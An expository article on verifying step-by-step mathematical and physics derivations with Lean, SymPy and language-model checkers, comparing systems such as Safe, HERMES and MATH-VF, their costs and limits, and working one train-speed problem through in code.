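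A Lean proof of a step was only weak evidence that the solution was right. Of the steps Lean proved, 56.7% came from solutions with the correct final answer, slightly more than the roughly 53.6% for all translated steps. The figure for unproved steps was 40.4%.

By the same counts, the prover failed on about 24% of steps from wrong solutions and about 14% of steps from correct ones. If each wrong solution has one bad step among a dozen good ones, even a perfect checker should show only a small difference. These figures therefore don't measure how well Safe finds wrong steps. Measuring that would require labels on individual steps, and Liu and colleagues had only the final answers.

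A failed proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong. If the prover gives up on one in seven steps in correct solutions, treating each failure as an error would reject most correct solutions longer than a few steps. Liu and colleagues therefore never relied on a single verdict. They fed the whole sequence of verdicts into a small neural network, which learned what sequences from correct solutions tend to look like.

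Ospanov and colleagues tested a later system, HERMES, in which the model solving the problem decides which steps to send to Lean. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the solver, the prover found a proof for 87% of the translated steps on MATH500 and 76% on the 2025 AIME, a harder American school competition. This measure, which they call coverage, excludes steps that the model never submitted or the system failed to translate, so it is narrower than the share of all steps that received a definite verdict.

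People also compared samples of the translations with the original steps and judged 86% faithful on MATH500 and 80% on AIME. Half the sampled steps had proofs. If the faithfulness rates are similar for steps with and without proofs, about 75% of the translated steps on MATH500 and about 61% on AIME had both a faithful statement and a proof. Liu and colleagues got a similar figure for Safe, 81% well aligned, but their judge was GPT-4o-mini, and weak judges tend to rate too highly.

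A faithful statement with a proof can still be worthless if it has a false premise. One step in the HERMES paper is that a huge power of 24 ends in 6 because its exponent is even and "24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even". The Lean version includes this rule as a premise for every even natural number n. The rule is false for n = 0, because 24⁰ is 1, and from a false premise Lean could also prove that the number ends in 7.

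### Which steps have no proof

The topic matters a good deal. Ospanov and colleagues sorted samples of 50 proved and 50 unproved steps from each benchmark:

| Topic | MATH500, proved | MATH500, no proof | AIME, proved | AIME, no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and polynomials | 21 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Geometry | 1 | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| Trigonometry | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sets and sequences | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
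| Functions | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The samples contain equal numbers of successes and failures, although successes were much more common overall. Correcting for this with the coverage figures gives a rough success rate for each topic. On MATH500, the rate is about 95% for equations and polynomials and 30% for geometry, and on AIME it is about 89% and 58%. These estimates are based on very few steps, especially in geometry, but they are encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to check algebra.

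Ospanov and colleagues connect the pattern to Mathlib, which has over 56,000 entries on algebra and about 5,800 on geometry. The differences are smaller in Safe's much larger set, where the prover succeeded on 82% of the algebra statements and 72% of the geometry statements. But only 873 of the 30,809 statements were geometry, perhaps because GPT-4o translated only the easier geometric steps, often just the arithmetic in them.

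### Choosing between answers

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a SymPy checker to pick the best of many solutions. They tested it on TPBench, a set of high-energy physics and cosmology problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research calculations at level 5. These problems are closer to real derivations than school competition problems are.

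A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem. The system evaluated each final formula at five sets of inputs to find and discard duplicates. A language-model agent then split every remaining solution into steps, wrote a SymPy script for each calculation, ran it and compared the output with the written line. The agent marked each solution 0 or 1, and repeated the process ten times. The system chose the solution with the highest average mark, and the model broke ties.

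The table gives the number of problems solved. The last column counts the problems for which at least one of the 50 solutions was right, which is the most any method of choosing a solution could achieve.

| Model and level | Problems | Most common answer | SymPy checker | Some solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 4 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 5 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
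| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 3 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| o4-mini-high, level 5 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The headline result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at level 5 rose from 36.4% to 54.5%, or two more problems out of eleven. The checker did better than the most common answer in four rows, equally well in two and worse in one. These results are encouraging, but a different sample of 50 solutions could easily change several rows by one problem each.

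When Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a plain critic, judging its own solutions without SymPy, it chose a correct one for 3 of the 11 level 5 problems, slightly below the average for a single attempt. With Gemini 2.0 Flash at level 3, the plain critic solved 2 of 11 problems and the SymPy checker solved 9. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since Gao and colleagues told the SymPy agent to go through every step but asked the plain critic only for a verdict on the whole solution.

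The agent divided solutions into an average of 8.2 steps and wrote scripts for 83% of them. In one cosmology problem, it recomputed an integral and found that the written result was off by a factor of σ, the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues do not report what share of wrong steps the agent caught or what share of correct steps it flagged.

SymPy could handle polynomials, ordinary derivatives and integrals, and residues. It could only partly handle limits and approximations, and it couldn't handle general tensor calculations or advanced path integrals. The agent sometimes marked correct solutions down because it couldn't verify such steps, treating an inconclusive check as a refutation. This penalized the most advanced work the most.

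On 20 of the harder AIME problems, Gemini 2.5 solved 16 both with the SymPy checker and by taking the most common answer. Gemini 2.0 solved 5 with the checker and 3 by taking the most common answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that symbolic checks matter more in physics, where the calculations are longer. That seems a reasonable guess, but 20 problems are too few to confirm it.

Lean has helped less with choosing answers. Liu and colleagues had each model write five solutions to a problem, then chose one. For Llama 3.1 on MATH500, a single answer was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing by Lean's verdicts alone gave 55.1%, using a trained reward model gave 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%. Combining two reward models without Lean gave 59.6%. Across the four models tested on this set, Lean plus a reward model beat the best pair of reward models by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

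MATH-VF shows that a checker's accuracy is only loosely connected to how much it helps choose among solutions. It judged more than 92% of whole solutions correctly. Yet when Zhou and Zhang used it to choose among eight solutions, it beat picking the most common answer by about half a point for two models and by 5 points for a third, and lost by 0.7 points for the fourth. Picking the most common answer already works well on these problems. The solutions that remain in dispute are the hard ones, and a checker's average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it judges those.

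### Correcting a solution while it is being written

The largest gains come from HERMES, which reports its verdicts to the model before it has finished. Ospanov and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem, with and without the checker:

| Model | MATH500 without | MATH500 with | AIME without | AIME with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 98.4% | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 97.2% | 19 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
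| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 91.2% | 6 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The paper's abstract reports a 40% improvement on AIME, a relative increase from 15 to 21. A score on 30 problems can easily move by two or three between runs, so no single row is strong evidence. But all three models improved on AIME and on two other sets, one of college problems and one of graduate-level applied mathematics.

When steps are checked seems to matter more than how strong the prover is. Ospanov and colleagues rebuilt Safe with the same newer translator and prover that HERMES uses. With the rebuilt Safe choosing the best of five finished solutions, the three models solved 18, 25 and 7 of the AIME problems, barely more than the 17, 25 and 7 they solved with the original Safe. HERMES did better with a single solution, presumably because it reports mistakes early enough for the model to change its solution, while Safe only chooses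 among finished ones.

It's less clear which part of HERMES helps. To submit a step, the model has to restate it in full with its assumptions, and this alone could expose an error. One experiment suggests that restating isn't the whole explanation. With DeepSeek-V3.1 solving the problems, Ospanov and colleagues removed the trained prover and left only Lean's built-in solvers. The model still restated its steps, but its AIME score fell from 20 to 15. When they kept the prover but removed the memory of earlier proved steps, the score fell to 18.

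Zhou and Zhang tried a similar loop with MATH-VF, sending the judge's comments on a failed solution back to the model that wrote it. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.6 points higher than when the model criticised its own work.

These gains don't measure how often a flagged step was wrong. Even a false alarm can help if it makes the model recheck a solution that has a mistake in a later step.

### Attempts, calls and dollars

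Comparing two short polynomials in SymPy takes a fraction of a second on a laptop. Nearly all the cost of the systems above comes from the language models that translate, prove and judge.

Liu and colleagues counted an average of 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step for Safe. Each attempt is a call to a language model, so a derivation with 200 steps would take about 1,600 calls. When they capped the proof attempts at 8 instead of 16, the average number of proof attempts fell to 2.67, and the prover still succeeded on more than 80% of the theorems. With that cap, the same derivation would take about 740 calls.

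The drop from 6.97 to 2.67 is too large for a prover that stops at its first success. Fewer than 20% of the theorems were still unproved after eight attempts, so another eight could add at most 1.6 to the average. Liu and colleagues may have run the attempts in batches. Either way, the later attempts helped very little.

HERMES allows four translation attempts and four proof attempts, and gives Lean up to 60 seconds to check each one. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it 5.5 times per problem on MATH500 and 10.4 times on AIME. Extra translation attempts helped more than extra proof attempts. On the applied mathematics problems, with four proof attempts, raising the translation attempts from one to four raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 16.6% to 30.3%. With four translation attempts, raising the proof attempts from one to four raised the score from 23.7% to 30.3%, and allowing sixteen added only another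 1.5 points. However, extra translation attempts also give the model that judges the back-translations more chances to approve an unfaithful statement.

The physics checker uses the most computation. With 8.2 steps per solution, scripts for 83% of those steps and ten repetitions, it runs about 68 scripts per solution, or about 3,400 for a problem if all 50 solutions give different formulas. Someone checking a single derivation needs only about 68 and could reasonably skip most of the repetitions.

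Prices for newer models come from Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, who had language models solve about 1,500 difficult integrals and used computer algebra to check the answers. One of their examples is the integral of x⁷ cos(x⁴), for which a model proposes ¼x⁴ sin(x⁴). Differentiating this gives

x⁷ cos(x⁴) + x³ sin(x⁴),

which has an extra term, so the answer is wrong. The system tells the model that the derivative doesn't match, and the model adds the missing ¼cos(x⁴), whose derivative cancels the extra term.

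For a definite integral, the check is numerical. A model gives ⅓ log 2 − 5/9 for the integral of x² log(1 + x) from 0 to 1. That is about −0.32, but the integral can't be negative because the function is never negative on that interval. The correct value is ⅔ log 2 − 5/18, about 0.18.

If the correction fails too, the model proposes a substitution or another way to rewrite the integral, computer algebra checks that the new form is equivalent, and the model tries again. Belyy and colleagues estimate these costs for 100 integrals:

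| Model | One attempt | With one correction | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $56.30 | $60.60 | $169.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $15.90 | $18.12 | $52.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $1.74 | $5.12 | $10.79 |

The total for GPT-5.5 Pro seems to count the first attempt twice. Calculated the same way as the other totals, it would be about $113. Even with that correction, the most expensive model in this table costs about ten times as much as the cheapest for the same set of stages. All three models use the same check, so there is a good case for having a cheap model make the proposals when computer algebra can reliably reject the bad ones.

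### Longer derivations

Suppose a checker wrongly flags a proportion f of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step in a correct derivation of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Even with a false-alarm rate of f = 5% per step, the checker flags an error in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of correct derivations with n = 20 steps.

| Steps | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
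|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

In practice, a checker's mistakes are rarely independent. If a parser misreads the letter i, it will probably do so on every line where the letter appears. False alarms then cluster in a few derivations, and more derivations have none. When f is 5%, the average is still one false alarm for every twenty correct steps, but a reader who finds the common cause can dismiss a whole cluster at once.

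Good results on short solutions can therefore be misleading about longer ones. In the case where all of MATH-VF's misjudgments of DeepSeek-V3's solutions were false alarms, it flagged 4.8% of the correct solutions. If those solutions had ten steps each, a length chosen only for illustration, the false-alarm rate was about 0.5% per step. At that rate, the checker would raise at least one false alarm on 39% of correct 100-step derivations.

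Gaps in coverage accumulate in the same way. If Lean has an 87% chance of proving each step, the best rate for HERMES, it has about a 6% chance of proving all 20. At 76%, the chance is 0.4%. Such a system will almost never prove every step of a long derivation. In a derivation of 200 steps, it would leave 26 to 48 for a person to read instead of all 200.

The chance of a false pass on a particular error doesn't depend on how many correct steps surround it. But longer derivations usually contain more errors, so the checker is more likely to miss at least one. If it misses 10% of errors, the chance that it misses at least one of three is 27%.

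Ospanov and colleagues derive an upper limit of N² + KTN² on the computation HERMES needs, where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the solution, T is the number of checked steps and K is the number of attempts at each. The N² appears because a language model's work for each new token grows with the length of the text before it, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length. For a solution of a given length, the limit rises linearly with the number of checked steps and with the number of attempts at each.

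That limit covers the case where every translation and proof is as long as the whole solution. If each step has a short statement with only a few premises, checking it takes about the same amount of computation wherever it comes in the derivation, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the total. The steps can also be checked at the same time, as Liu and colleagues point out, so with enough computers the waiting time need not grow.

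### Research papers

By mid-2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs of whole research results, far beyond what the provers in Safe and HERMES could do. In June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, under his direction, had written a complete Lean formalization of a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. In August, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, together with Lean formalizations. The results were on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least ten years.

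OpenAI put the cost of solving each of the ten problems at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026 - Link Blog*, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The figure also isn't the cost of checking a paper someone else has written.

Still, given these results, a current model with a larger budget would probably prove many of the steps that HERMES left unproved, which would raise the coverage figures. HERMES used a translator and a prover with only 8 billion parameters each, and gave them four attempts. Stronger provers will help less with the errors that the inequality judge missed, because it was not set up to check those lines.

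A proof of the final theorem also doesn't check every line in the paper, as the Navier–Stokes comparison showed. Checking every line requires a Lean statement for each one. Safe averages about eight model calls per step, so a paper with 400 steps would need around 3,200 calls, and people would still have to compare the 400 statements with the text.

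## What the checks cannot settle: modelling choices and whether a theorem applies

In the shirt problem that Liu and colleagues checked, a 60% discount lowers the price to $14.40. The original price p therefore satisfies 14.40 = 0.4p, which gives $36. A writer who reads "60% off" as "60% of" will start from 14.40 = 0.6p and get $24. Both divisions are correct, so SymPy and Lean will accept both derivations.

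The mistake is in the writer's own equation, so even a perfect translation wouldn't help. Checking the algebra can show that a price follows from an equation, but not that the equation describes the sale.

### Whether the equations fit the problem

In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) ask whether a proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system under study. A proof assistant can settle only the first question. In their example, a particle has positive mass m and velocity v, and its kinetic energy is ½mv². Lean proves that this energy is never negative. The proof is valid, but the formula is badly wrong for a particle moving near the speed of light, and the proof does not prevent someone from applying it to such a particle.

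Chemistry has cases much like the shirt. The Langmuir model predicts how much of a surface a gas will cover. It treats the surface as a fixed number of identical sites, each of which can hold one molecule. Let S be the concentration of empty sites, A the concentration of occupied ones and p the pressure. Molecules stick to the surface at a rate k₁pS and leave it at a rate k₂A. At equilibrium these rates are equal, so A = KpS, where K = k₁/k₂. The occupied share of the surface is then

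A/(S + A) = Kp/(1 + Kp).

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, used Lean to prove Langmuir's formula, Kp/(1 + Kp), for the fraction of surface sites occupied by a gas at pressure p. The formula assumes that each molecule takes up one site. But the molecules of some gases split in two on the surface, and each half takes up a site. The rates of adsorption and desorption are then k₁pS² and k₂A², where S and A are the concentrations of empty and occupied sites. Setting these rates equal, with K = k₁/k₂, gives an occupied fraction of √(Kp)/(1 + √(Kp)). Lean can prove that formula too, but only an experiment can show which one describes a given gas and surface.

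Bobbin and colleagues also formalized BET theory, which extends the Langmuir model to gas that settles in many layers. When one of them described the proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." The proof shows that the formula follows from the assumptions, which are often far from reality. The researchers agree that it doesn't show that the theory matches the real world.

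Approximations are harder to check because the written line is usually false as an equation. For a pendulum that swings through small angles, textbooks replace sin θ with θ. An equivalence test will refute this step at θ = 1, where sin θ is about 0.84. A translator might avoid this by adding sin θ = θ as a premise, but its only real solution is θ = 0, so the theorem would apply only to a pendulum hanging straight down.

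Krippendorf and colleagues recommend stating the size of the error and the range of validity. For the pendulum, a suitable statement is |sin θ − θ| ≤ |θ|³/6, which holds for every real θ. At 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the error is less than 0.0002.

Whether the approximation sin θ ≈ θ is accurate enough depends on what the writer wants to know. A pendulum that swings 0.1 radians to each side takes about 0.06% longer per full swing than the approximation predicts. This hardly matters for one swing, but after about 800 full swings the pendulum will be at the opposite end from where the formula puts it. A bound on the error in sin θ doesn't by itself bound the error in the final answer, which needs its own proof.

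Definitions can hide a modelling choice even more thoroughly. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, consider the exercise of showing that an object accelerating steadily from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. A translator could define the distance as ½at² and then prove that the distance equals ½at². Lean would accept this, although the proof contains no physics at all. A faithful version starts from the motion itself:

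```
theorem distance_from_rest (x v : ℝ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)
    (hv : ∀ t, HasDerivAt v a t)
    (hx₀ : x 0 = 0) (hv₀ : v 0 = 0) (t : ℝ) :
    x t = a * t^2 / 2
```

The hypotheses are that v is the rate of change of the position x, that v changes at the constant rate a, and that x and v both start at zero. The proof then requires integrating twice, which is the purpose of the exercise.

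Yin and colleagues argue that a proof assistant can't check this kind of modelling even in principle. They think physics is more prone to the problem than mathematics because physics texts often use the same words for an object and its mathematical model. In the exercise above, "distance" can mean either something measured with a tape or a function of t.

### Whether a theorem applies

A derivation can also go wrong between two correct calculations, when it uses a theorem whose conditions don't hold. Take the function

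f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/(x² + y²)²

on the square where x and y both run from 0 to 1. Integrating over y first gives y/(x² + y²), which is 1/(1 + x²) between the limits. Integrating that over x gives π/4. But integrating over x first gives −x/(x² + y²), which is −1/(1 + y²) between the limits, and the final result is −π/4.

Differentiation confirms every antiderivative in both calculations. If a derivation starts with the integral over y on the inside and then changes the order, each integration passes this check, but the change of order, the only false step, gives the result the wrong sign.

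Fubini's theorem allows the change if the integral of |f| over the square is finite, but here it is infinite. Near the corner (0, 0), |f| is of size 1/r², where r is the distance from the corner. A thin arc at that distance has an area proportional to r, so the integral of |f| behaves like the integral of 1/r, which diverges as r approaches 0.

SymPy can refute this swap by evaluating both orders and comparing π/4 with −π/4. But people often change the order because they can't do the integral as it stands, and then there may be no exact value to compare. Numerical integration can sometimes supply an approximate value, but it is least reliable near a point like this corner, where the function is unbounded. In any case, SymPy tests only the formulas on either side of the step, not the conditions of the theorem meant to justify it.

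Lean can check those conditions. Mathlib's theorem for changing the order of integration requires f to be integrable over the whole region, so a proof that uses the theorem must also prove integrability. The function above is not integrable, so the proof fails. But if the translator adds a premise that the two iterated integrals are equal, Lean will accept the swap without checking integrability. For this function the premise amounts to π/4 = −π/4, so Lean can use it to prove any statement.

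| What the checker does | Does it check that f is integrable? |
|---|---|
| SymPy differentiates each antiderivative | No |
| SymPy evaluates both orders and compares them | No, but a difference refutes the swap |
| Lean applies Mathlib's theorem | Yes |
| Lean has the swapped equation as a premise | No |
| Lean proves that the two orders agree in some other way | No, but the equation is still true |

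The last row can matter when someone wants to check the reasoning as well as the result. Integrating xy/(x² + y²)² over the square where x and y run from −1 to 1 gives 0 in both orders, because positive and negative values cancel. The integral of its absolute value is infinite, so Fubini's theorem doesn't apply. Lean can still prove that the two orders agree, even though a writer who cited Fubini's theorem for that step would have given an invalid reason.

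Yin and colleagues found an example of an assumed conclusion in an existing set of tasks for Lean provers. The task is to prove what phase estimation, a quantum algorithm for finding an eigenvalue, does to a combination of two eigenvectors. The Lean statement assumes the algorithm's effect on a single eigenvector instead of constructing the algorithm. The rest follows in one line because quantum operations are linear.

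Mathlib doesn't contain every theorem, so a translator sometimes has to assume one. Another exercise that Yin and colleagues formalized refers the reader to Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which isn't in Mathlib, so they had to find a different proof. When no other proof is available, it's much safer to assume the general theorem than its conclusion for the case at hand. For the double integral, the assumption would be that the two orders of integration give the same result for every integrable function. That assumption is true, and Lean would still require a proof that f is integrable before applying it to f.

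### Errors and assumptions that formalization exposed

The best-documented error of this kind comes from particle physics. The two-Higgs-doublet model extends the Standard Model by adding a second set of Higgs fields. Physicists need to know when its potential energy is stable, meaning it can't fall without limit. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for this, but Tooby-Smith (2026) showed in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* that the condition is wrong.

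Apart from the point where all the fields are zero, the potential has the form

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k).

Here K is a positive number measuring the overall size of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 describing their direction. The published condition was that, for every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

This is correct for any single direction. If J₄ is positive, V is an upward-opening parabola in K, so it has a minimum, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) when J₂ is negative. But stability requires a single lower bound for all directions, and the minima for different directions may not have one.

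Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. It has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are components of k. In the directions with k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t, the lowest value of V is about −1/t² for small t, which is −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01. At t = 0, J₂, J₄ and V are all zero. The potential therefore meets the published condition in every direction but has no lower bound.

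These formulas would have passed an algebra check. The mistake is in the order of "for every direction" and "there is a lower limit", because each direction can have its own lower limit without a single limit holding for all of them. Yin and colleagues found a related mistake in a Lean statement meant to express that a quantity f(m) shrinks at least as fast as K/m for some constant K. The statement let K depend on m, which made it trivial, since K = m f(m) always works.

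Tooby-Smith wasn't looking for an error in the 2006 paper, which seemed easy to formalize and likely to be right. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith doesn't expect it to affect later work much. Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, have since corrected the paper. In the boundary case, they now require a single constant C with J₂² ≤ C J₄ for all directions in which J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive.

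Because this was one of the first physics research papers that anyone tried to formalize, Tooby-Smith worries that many others contain similar errors. One error in such a small sample is a poor basis for estimating how common such errors are, but this one remained in a standard reference for twenty years.

BET theory didn't turn out to be wrong, but formalizing it brought out two assumptions. The derivation adds up infinitely many layers of gas, using the sums

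x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x) and x + 2x² + 3x³ + … = x/(1 − x)²,

where x is proportional to the pressure. For positive x, these sums are finite only if x is less than 1, so the Lean theorem needs that as a hypothesis. The final formula gives the amount of gas, relative to one complete layer, as

Cx/((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx)),

where C is a constant. The formula produces numbers outside the permitted range too. With C = 1 and x = 2 it gives −2, a negative amount of gas.

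The other assumption comes from the original 1938 paper, which identifies the pressure where x = 1 with the saturation pressure, at which the gas condenses. The two are taken to be the same because the amount of gas becomes infinite at both. Bobbin and colleagues point out that this works only if C is at least 1, because for smaller C the formula also becomes infinite at x = 1/(1 − C). They couldn't complete this part in Lean and made the equality of the two pressures a premise. The extra point lies above x = 1, where the sums no longer converge, so keeping the earlier condition x < 1 would probably make the argument work. That condition is easy to miss once the derivation has replaced the sums with a formula that doesn't include it.

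Language models can now carry out much larger formalizations and find gaps in the same way. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a paper in algebra, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalizing almost the whole paper. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in the arguments for two cases, which several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. A comparison with the manuscript then showed that parts of the main Lean theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted the theorem with those hypotheses, so its check did not reveal the problem.

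### Missing cases and answers to a different question

A derivation can consist entirely of valid steps and still be incomplete. To solve |x − 2| = 3, a writer might assume x ≥ 2, replace |x − 2| with x − 2 and get x = 5. Each step is valid under that assumption, and 5 is a solution. But the writer has forgotten the case x < 2, which gives the other solution, x = −1. A step checker won't report the omission because it checks only the lines that were written.

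Adding a step that claims the cases cover every possibility can catch a missing case. If a derivation solves |x − 2| = 3 by considering only x ≥ 2, the added claim is that every real number x satisfies x ≥ 2, which is false at x = 0. A Lean theorem that |x − 2| = 3 if and only if x = 5 also fails, because the missing case gives a second solution, x = −1. But someone has to notice that the derivation needs such a claim, and a writer who forgot the case is unlikely to add it.

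A more extreme omission is to try a few examples and treat the result as general. Sheng and colleagues saw this often enough in solutions to inequality problems that they built a separate language-model judge to detect it. On solutions that people had labelled, this judge was right 91% of the time, and a judge for gaps in the logic was right 96% of the time. Both did much better than the judge for calculation errors described earlier, although all these figures come from the development set and may be somewhat high. Still, the pattern suggests using language models to look for missing arguments and computer algebra to check the calculations.

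Valid steps can also answer the wrong question. In the shirt problem, 36 − 14.40 = 21.60 is correct, but it is the size of the discount. A subtler example is a training problem from Sheng and colleagues, which asks for the largest constant C such that

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. The solution printed in the paper uses a standard inequality to show that the left side is at least 3√2/2, gives that as the answer and stops. This shows that C = 3√2/2 works, but not that no larger constant does. The missing line is that the left side equals 3√2/2 when a = b = c = 1/2.

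Without such a line, a much worse solution would also pass. Square roots are never negative, so the left side is at least 0, and someone could answer C = 0 without a false step. A checker that tests only whether each line follows can't distinguish these two answers unless it is also given the original question as a goal, including the word "largest".

### Partial remedies

Dimensional analysis tests whether both sides of an equation have the same kind of unit. The Physics Derivation Graph project stores the dimensions of each symbol as seven exponents, one each for quantities such as length, mass and time. A period T has exponent 1 for time and a frequency f has exponent −1, with 0 for the rest, so T = 1/f is consistent but T = f is not. SymPy can compare dimensions, but the user has to declare them for every symbol. The project's script for this check was still unfinished in late 2025.

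The test is most useful for the opening equations of a derivation, which don't follow from any earlier line. But it can't detect a wrong sign or numerical factor. For example, 14.40 = 0.4p and 14.40 = 0.6p both have dollars on each side, and π/4 and −π/4 are both plain numbers.

Limiting cases can catch some errors that dimensional analysis misses. When Bobbin and colleagues first submitted their paper, one version of the Langmuir formula was misprinted as A/S = Kp/(1 + Kp). The left side should have been the occupied share of all the sites, but A/S is the ratio of occupied to empty sites. Neither the authors nor the reviewers noticed the error, and a reader of the online version found it. The dimensions are consistent because S and the total number of sites have the same units. Both sides are zero at zero pressure, and they nearly agree at low pressure. But at high pressure the surface fills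 up, so S approaches zero and A/S grows without limit, while the right side never exceeds 1.

An algebra check would also have caught this misprint, because the line doesn't follow from A = KpS. Limiting cases are more valuable when the premises are wrong, provided someone knows independently what should happen in the limit. It's best to try several, since two of the three limits above don't reveal this error.

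Special cases can test definitions in the same way. If someone defined kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv², Lean could still prove that it is never negative. Calculating the work done by a constant force would expose the mistake. A force ma that pushes an object from rest over a distance d does work mad, which equals ½mv² because v² = 2ad. Krippendorf and colleagues compare such facts to programmers' unit tests, and say that many physics projects require them before accepting a definition.

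Heavy use of a definition is also some evidence that it's right. In the library that Yin and colleagues built from a quantum computing textbook, as many as 159 of the book's numbered items rely on the same basic matrices, so an error in one of those matrices would have to go undetected in all of those proofs. They don't regard this as a guarantee, and a definition written for a single derivation hasn't been tested in this way.

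For word problems, the most direct remedy is to put the answer back into the problem. Suppose the sale price after a 60% discount is $14.40. An original price of $24 is wrong, because the discount would take off $14.40 and leave $9.60. An original price of $36 is right, because the discount takes off $21.60 and leaves $14.40. The check has to start from the wording, because 24 will always satisfy 14.40 = 0.6p, the wrong equation that produced it. Someone who misread "60% off" may well misread it again, so it's better to give the problem and the answer, without the derivation, to another person or model. Even then, the check won't find a missing solution. For example, 5 satisfies |x − 2| = 3, so it passes even if the solver missed −1.

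Someone still has to judge the assumptions, but a checker can help by listing them. In Lean, the hypotheses of the final theorem provide much of this list. Krippendorf and colleagues advise writing physical assumptions as hypotheses instead of adding them to Lean as axioms, which can contradict each other and undermine later results. Hypotheses also make clear that a result is conditional, and a reader can consider whether each one holds for the system in question without rereading the algebra. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that points out missing assumptions and boundary cases in a research paper and recommends repairs, but leaves the author to decide what the paper will claim.

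The list needs to include definitions as well as hypotheses. In the version of the acceleration exercise that defines the distance as ½at², the theorem has no hypotheses, so a reader who checked only the hypotheses would find nothing to question.

A short list of unproved hypotheses can still leave much to prove. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a sixty-page paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the argument was very unlikely to be correct and suggested formalizing it. Lean confirmed large parts of it, but the author could not get one step verified and had to leave it as a hypothesis. Anyone judging the paper can now start from that statement instead of from page one. But the statement may be as hard to prove as the original claim, and the Lean check does not show whether it is true.

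## One derivation checked from start to finish

A train covers 120 km at a steady speed. If it went 10 km/h faster, the trip would take an hour less. To find the speed v, a writer derives these lines:

1. 120/v − 120/(v + 10) = 1
2. 120(v + 10) − 120v = v(v + 10)
3. v² + 10v − 1200 = 0
4. (v + 40)(v − 30) = 0
5. v = 30

Line 1 comes from the word problem, in which the trip takes 120/v hours at the actual speed and 120/(v + 10) hours at the higher speed. The four algebraic steps to check come after line 1.

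### The four algebra steps

For SymPy, it's convenient to move everything in each equation to the left side:

```
from sympy import symbols, cancel, expand, solve
v = symbols('v')
line1 = 120/v - 120/(v + 10) - 1
line2 = 120*(v + 10) - 120*v - v*(v + 10)
line3 = v**2 + 10*v - 1200
line4 = (v + 40)*(v - 30)

cancel(line1*v*(v + 10) - line2)   # 0
expand(line2 + line3)              # 0
expand(line3 - line4)              # 0
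solve(line4, v)                    # [-40, 30]
```

In Lean, each step gets its own theorem:

```
theorem step_2 (v : ℝ) (hv : 0 < v)
    (h : 120 / v - 120 / (v + 10) = 1) :
    120 * (v + 10) - 120 * v = v * (v + 10) := by
  field_simp at h
  linarith

theorem step_3 (v : ℝ)
    (h : 120 * (v + 10) - 120 * v = v * (v + 10)) :
    v^2 + 10*v - 1200 = 0 := by
  linear_combination -h

theorem step_4 (v : ℝ) :
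    v^2 + 10*v - 1200 = (v + 40) * (v - 30) := by
  ring

theorem step_5 (v : ℝ) (hv : 0 < v)
    (h : (v + 40) * (v - 30) = 0) : v = 30 := by
  obtain h₁ | h₂ := mul_eq_zero.mp h
  · linarith
  · linarith
```

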